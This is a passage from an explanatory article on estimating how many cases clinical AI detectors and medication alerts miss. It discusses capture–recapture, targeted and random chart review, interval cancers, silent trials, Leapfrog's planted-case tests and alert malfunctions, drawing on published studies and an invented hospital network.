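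The programme also looked only for the radiologists' misses. To find the software's misses, a hospital has to review scans in which the radiologist reported a problem and the software found none, or have someone read all the scans again. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) describes both a review of disagreements and a full second reading at a hospital in Melbourne. In a set of 2,916 head scans, Aidoc's software flagged 20 whose reports mentioned no bleeding. Half of these were false alarms, and the researchers counted two as true misses by the radiologists. A neuroradiologist then read 1,446 later scans, flagged or not, and found 30 haemorrhages that the software had missed, which gave it a sensitivity of 85.7%.

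### Cases that every reader misses

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three algorithms for detecting brain haemorrhage on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists had already read each scan in routine care. Both radiologists and all three algorithms found no haemorrhage in 3,517 of the scans, and the researchers counted these as negative without looking at them again. They reviewed the other 385 and confirmed a haemorrhage in 176.

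Every sensitivity in the study is a share of those 176 cases. Aidoc's algorithm found 159 of them, or 90.3%, while the other two found 61.4% and 63.6%. If all five readers missed a haemorrhage, it is among the 3,517 scans and counts as a correct negative for each reader. Ten such cases would lower Aidoc's sensitivity to 159 / 186, or 85%, though the ratios between the three algorithms' sensitivities would not change.

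Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that shared misses are possible, but think these are unlikely to include clinically important haemorrhages because two radiologists read every scan. Yet both radiologists missed eight of the 176 known cases, which were found only because at least one algorithm flagged them. A fourth algorithm might have found more. To rule out ten or more shared misses with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed to reread about 900 of the 3,517 scans and find no haemorrhage.

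### Estimating what both detectors missed

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two detectors' findings to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and public health researchers use it to estimate how many patients are missing from disease registers.

Suppose pharmacists who do not see the alerts screen the invented network's visits by their own method and find 500 treatment errors. The alert had flagged 400 of them.

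| | Pharmacists found it | Pharmacists did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert flagged it | 400 | 400 |
| Alert did not flag it | 100 | unknown |

The alert flagged 80% of the errors that the pharmacists found. If those errors are typical, it flags 80% of all errors, so its 800 correct flags imply a total of 1,000. The two detectors together found 900, which leaves 100 that both missed. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of case reporting in Belgium, gives the same calculation as a formula:

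missed by both = b × c / a

Here a is the number of cases that both sources found, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them found. When counts are small, researchers often use Chapman's version, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*:

total cases = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases each source found, and m is the number both found. The formula gives an estimate even if m is zero. For the network, it also gives a total of about 1,000.

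The estimated number of missing cases can be large. *Prevalence of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in the United States* cites an analysis of a national register of ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Three data sources had identified 15,927 patients in 2014, and the analysis used capture–recapture to estimate that they had missed another 12,578, or 44% of the total.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied the method at a hospital in France, lists the conditions the method requires. The sources must define a case in the same way and cover the same population, place and period. Researchers must match the shared cases correctly. The sources must also be independent, meaning that a case's presence in one source doesn't change its chance of being in the other.

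Independence is the hardest condition for clinical alerts to meet. In World B, 3,000 of the network's 4,000 errors might be of a kind that both the alert and the pharmacists miss, such as a necessary drug that the clinician never prescribed. The counts could still match those in the table, and the method would again estimate 100 errors missed by both, when the true number was 3,100.

The Stockholm scans provide a test of the formula, because the other readers found some of the haemorrhages that any given pair missed. The table applies the formula to three pairs of readers, using the study's counts.

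| Pair | Found by both | Found by only one | Estimated missed by both | Known to be missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second radiologists | 152 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| First radiologist and Aidoc | 142 | 27 | 1 | 7 |
| Second radiologist and Aidoc | 153 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

The formula's estimate is too low for every pair, even without counting haemorrhages that all five readers missed. The second radiologist found every haemorrhage the first had found, as we would expect if the second could see the first one's report. Aidoc's algorithm found 93% of the haemorrhages that the first radiologist found, but only 71% of those the first radiologist missed. Most of the haemorrhages that the radiologists missed were very small and shallow, so they were probably harder for the software to find too.

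*Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions using surveillance data* describes log-linear models, which use the overlaps among three or more lists to adjust for dependence between them, such as when two lists tend to include the same patients. The models still need an assumption about the cases that are on no list, so they cannot reveal a type of case that all the lists miss.

When detectors tend to miss the same cases, capture–recapture underestimates the number of missed cases and overestimates the alert's sensitivity. If the pharmacists in the example mostly notice the same errors as the alert, the network should treat 80% as an upper limit on the alert's sensitivity.

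### Targeted or random review

Some pathology laboratories use AI as a second reader. At Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel, a system checks breast biopsies after a pathologist has made a diagnosis, and raises an alert if it finds signs of a more serious condition than the pathologist reported. Its threshold selects roughly the most suspicious 5% of slides for another look. Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, argue that this is more productive than the usual quality check of rereading a random share of slides. At least one author is affiliated with Ibex Medical Analytics, the company that makes the system.

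Missed cancers are rare, so pathologists who reread random slides will spend almost all their time confirming correct diagnoses. Suppose 10,000 slides that pathologists called benign include ten with a missed cancer. A random 5% of the slides would have about a 40% chance of including any of the ten. If the AI system ranked nine of the ten among its most suspicious 5%, pathologists could find all nine by rereading the same number of slides, and nine patients could get the right treatment. Rereading a flagged slide is also quicker, because the alert points to a specific area. At Maccabi, the alerts added only about 1% to the pathologists' working time.

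The results from routine use support this argument. The system processed 5,954 cases between March 2020 and June 2021, and a quarter of its alerts led pathologists to order more tissue sections or stains. Sandbank and colleagues describe four patients whose diagnosis changed. One was a 30-year-old woman whose original report described a cancer confined to the milk ducts, with suspected early invasion. After an alert, the pathologist found several areas of invasive cancer, of a type that affects the choice of treatment. The researchers did not review a random sample for comparison, but reviewing cases flagged by a good second reader will almost certainly find more missed cancers than reviewing the same number of random cases.

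Targeted review can find missed cancers, but it doesn't establish how many there are. If it finds nine, the other 95% of slides could contain one more or fifty more, depending on whether the AI system overlooks the same cancers as the pathologists. Sandbank and colleagues report that the system had a sensitivity of 98% for invasive cancer in routine use, but they measured this against the pathologists' final reports, so a cancer that both the pathologist and the system missed would count as a correct negative.

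A hospital can divide its chart-review time between the two tasks. Suppose reviewers at the invented network have time to read 600 charts, and a second model ranks the 49,000 unflagged visits by how suspicious they look. The reviewers read the 400 most suspicious charts and a random sample of 200 from the other 48,600.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors in the 400 most suspicious charts | 100 | 100 |
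| Missed errors in the other 48,600 charts | 100 | 3,100 |
| Errors the reviewers expect in the random 200 | 0.4 | 13 |

The targeted charts yield 100 errors in either world, so the reviewers need the random charts to tell which world the network is in. If they find 13 errors in the random charts, they can scale up that number to estimate that the other 48,600 charts contain about 3,160 errors. They then add the 100 errors from the targeted charts without scaling them up, which gives a sensitivity of about 20%. In World A, the random charts will contain no errors about two-thirds of the time. When that happens, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 730 errors in the other charts, so sensitivity is at least 49%.

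Reviewing a random sample leaves less time for the most suspicious charts. If the next 200 most suspicious charts contained another 20 errors, the network would leave nearly all of those uncorrected in order to get its estimate. A network with a recent estimate could reasonably do only targeted review for a while, but one that has never made an estimate should not.

### What happens to patients later

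Some missed cases become known when the patient gets worse. Cancer screening programmes look for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result but before the next scheduled screening. They can find these by linking their lists of screened people to a cancer registry, which records diagnoses across a region or country. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and finds 50 cancers, and the registry shows 20 interval cancers among the women with negative results. Because the programme has followed everyone with a negative result, it can calculate its sensitivity, which is 50 / 70, or 71%.

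Studies of AI often omit this step. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies with about a million examinations in total. Only seven of the studies linked women with negative results to a registry, while the other six reported only the cancers that screening had found. (Elsewhere the review says that 11 of the studies included interval cancers, which is hard to reconcile with this count.)

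The pooled analysis found that screening with AI detected about as many cancers as conventional screening (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07). This is good evidence about the relative number of cancers found, but it does not show how many cancers both methods missed.

Leaving out the registry can also make the AI system seem less accurate than it is. Most of the studies applied AI to old mammograms that radiologists had already read. If the system flagged a woman whom the radiologists had not called back, she would have had no biopsy at the time. Unless a later diagnosis appears in the data, a cancer that the system correctly detected will be counted as a false alarm.

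Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed cases. Some grow so fast that they were not there at the time of screening. Other cancers are missed but grow so slowly that the next round of screening finds them, and the programme counts them as successes. Collecting the data also takes years, by which time the hospital may be using a different version of the AI system.

For other kinds of alert, hospitals can review unflagged patients who soon return, go to intensive care unexpectedly, or die. These groups are likely to contain a higher proportion of missed cases than a random sample. Suppose again that a quarter of uncorrected treatment errors in World A lead to a hospital admission, so the 200 missed errors cause 50 admissions. If 1,000 unflagged visits are followed by an admission for any reason, reviewers will find that errors caused 5% of those admissions. In a random sample of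 unflagged charts, 0.4% would contain an error.

This review would measure how many unflagged visits involve a missed error that leads to an admission, which is about one in every 1,000. It would not find most of the 150 missed errors that did not lead to an admission. The network could estimate the total by multiplying the 50 errors that led to an admission by four, but only if it knew from another source that a quarter of missed errors lead to one.

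Each outcome leaves out some patients. Return visits include fairly mild harm, but they leave out patients who go to another clinic or stay at home. Hospitals record every unplanned transfer to intensive care, but some patients deteriorate and die on an ordinary ward. Deaths are the hardest to overlook, but most have nothing to do with a missed alert, and reviewers often disagree about which were preventable. Once the alerts are live, a hospital also cannot calculate sensitivity by comparing harm in flagged and unflagged patients, because good alerts prevent some of the harm.

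### Silent running before launch

A hospital can avoid that last problem by running the system before launch and logging its alerts without showing them to clinicians. This is called silent running, shadow mode or a silent trial. The hidden alerts cannot affect which patients get tests or treatment, so outcomes in flagged and unflagged patients reflect ordinary care.

Silent running also shows how a system performs on a hospital's own patients and data. *AI as an intervention* recommends it for measuring how a model behaves when conditions differ from those in its training data. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that first ran its software silently, then used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent running can assess diagnostic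 performance and technical reliability, but cannot directly show whether a system reduces pathologists' workload, because nobody is using its results.

Someone still has to determine which unflagged patients had the problem. *The silent trial* illustrates silent running with a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery for it, and acknowledge that the decision to operate can depend on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. If a patient had an obstruction but no operation, and the model did not flag the image, the missed case would count as a correct negative. The sensitivity measured by silent running is therefore only as reliable as the method for identifying cases.

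The figure also goes out of date. Once the alerts are visible, clinicians may write different notes and order different tests, which changes the data the system receives. The vendor may update the model, or the hospital may change the threshold. Repeating the silent run would mean switching off alerts that clinicians have come to rely on. The hospital can run a new version silently alongside the current one, but the current version's alerts will affect the outcomes.

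*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials varied widely in their terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance existed. A vendor who says a system has passed a silent trial could therefore mean anything from a check that the software ran reliably to a full count of missed cases. A hospital should ask how the trial identified cases among patients the system didn't flag.

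### Planted test cases

Testers can also plant a known number of errors in the records of invented patients and count how many trigger an alert. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys US hospitals on patient safety, has tested medication-ordering systems this way since 2009. Relias Media's *Leapfrog Group Finds Hospitals Implementing Safety Systems but Not Fully Utilizing* reports that the group uses a simulation because there is no good measure of how often medication errors happen in hospitals.

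*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records every warning that appears. Most of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes safe orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose systems produce too many alerts for these. Hospitals have at most six hours to finish.

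The average hospital's system warned about 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. The 2018 average was 98.4% for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% for drugs that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, put recent overall scores at about 75%. To meet Leapfrog's current standard, a system must alert prescribers to at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026).

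The test can reveal problems that a vendor's own results would not. Co and colleagues tested a widely used drug database with all its alerts switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same database averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to how hospitals set up the product, including which alerts they turn off to reduce alert fatigue. In 2024, 16 hospitals in one health system, all using the same software, scored from 26% to 89%.

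A planted-case test gives a true detection rate for the planted errors, but these may differ from the errors that clinicians make, and the test does not measure how common each type of error is in practice. Suppose a system catches 98% of allergy errors and 33% of diagnosis errors. Its sensitivity would be 82% in a hospital where three-quarters of errors involved allergies and the rest involved diagnoses, but 49% if those proportions were reversed.

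Test patients also tend to have more complete records than real ones. Co and colleagues note that most hospitals find it hard to keep pregnancy status up to date, so an alert that works for a fictitious pregnant patient may fail for a real one. The invented network could get a perfect result with a test patient on warfarin because the tester would remember to enter warfarin in the medicine list.

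Even so, the scores have some connection to real harm. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each 5% increase in a hospital's score was associated with about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, though this may be because better-run hospitals do well on both measures.

Co and colleagues recommend testing AI systems for medication ordering in a similar way at least once a year. They expect these systems to vary even more between hospitals than rule-based ones do, and their performance to drift as the data change.

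### Incident reports

Staff can report missed cases and often explain how the error happened, which statistics cannot show. Their reports can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. For example, a single report that the system overlooked warfarin because it was missing from a patient's list of medicines could lead the network to change how clinics record drugs.

Staff reports provide examples of missed cases but do not show how often the system misses them. Staff report a missed case only if they notice it, recognise that the alert should have caught it, and take the time to write it down, and the hospital does not know how often they do all three. If staff in the network reported 40 missed errors one year and 80 the next, the system might be missing twice as many errors, or staff might have become better at reporting them. A hospital that treated fewer reports as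 a sign of safety would also reward departments that reported less.

A hospital can use incident reports to help estimate the number of missed cases if it combines them with another source. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* used reports of side effects as one of its two lists for capture–recapture. But staff are more likely to report severe cases, which are also more likely to appear in other records, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

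### Alerts that stop working

Staff are especially unlikely to report an alert that has stopped appearing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes several such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function each year in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, the hospital changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 but did not update the alert.

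Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. Patients who started the drug later got no alert, and the number of alerts fell slowly. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration with test patients. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 alerts had failed to appear by then, though one patient could account for several. A review of the alerts that did appear would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

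The team then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and found that another alert, a reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds, had stopped for 850 days. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking without specifying which values should match, so no child could meet them. Two other malfunctions at the hospital produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately.

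Such failures seem to be common. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one malfunction of this general kind, although the sample was small and not representative. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various organisations, including alerts that failed to appear.

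Counting alerts is an easy way to detect a sudden failure. The invented network gets about 19 flags a week, so a week with none would be a clear warning. A smaller drop would be harder to notice, because the weekly count could range from about 11 to 28 by chance. If a fault stopped one flag in five, it might take two months or more to be reasonably sure of it. Counting alerts also can't reveal errors that the system has never been able to detect.

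Regular checks with test patients can catch failures that affect only some alerts. A daily check could have revealed the amiodarone fault soon after the code changed, but only if staff had re-entered the drug each time. A test patient set up before the change would have kept the old code and still triggered the alert.
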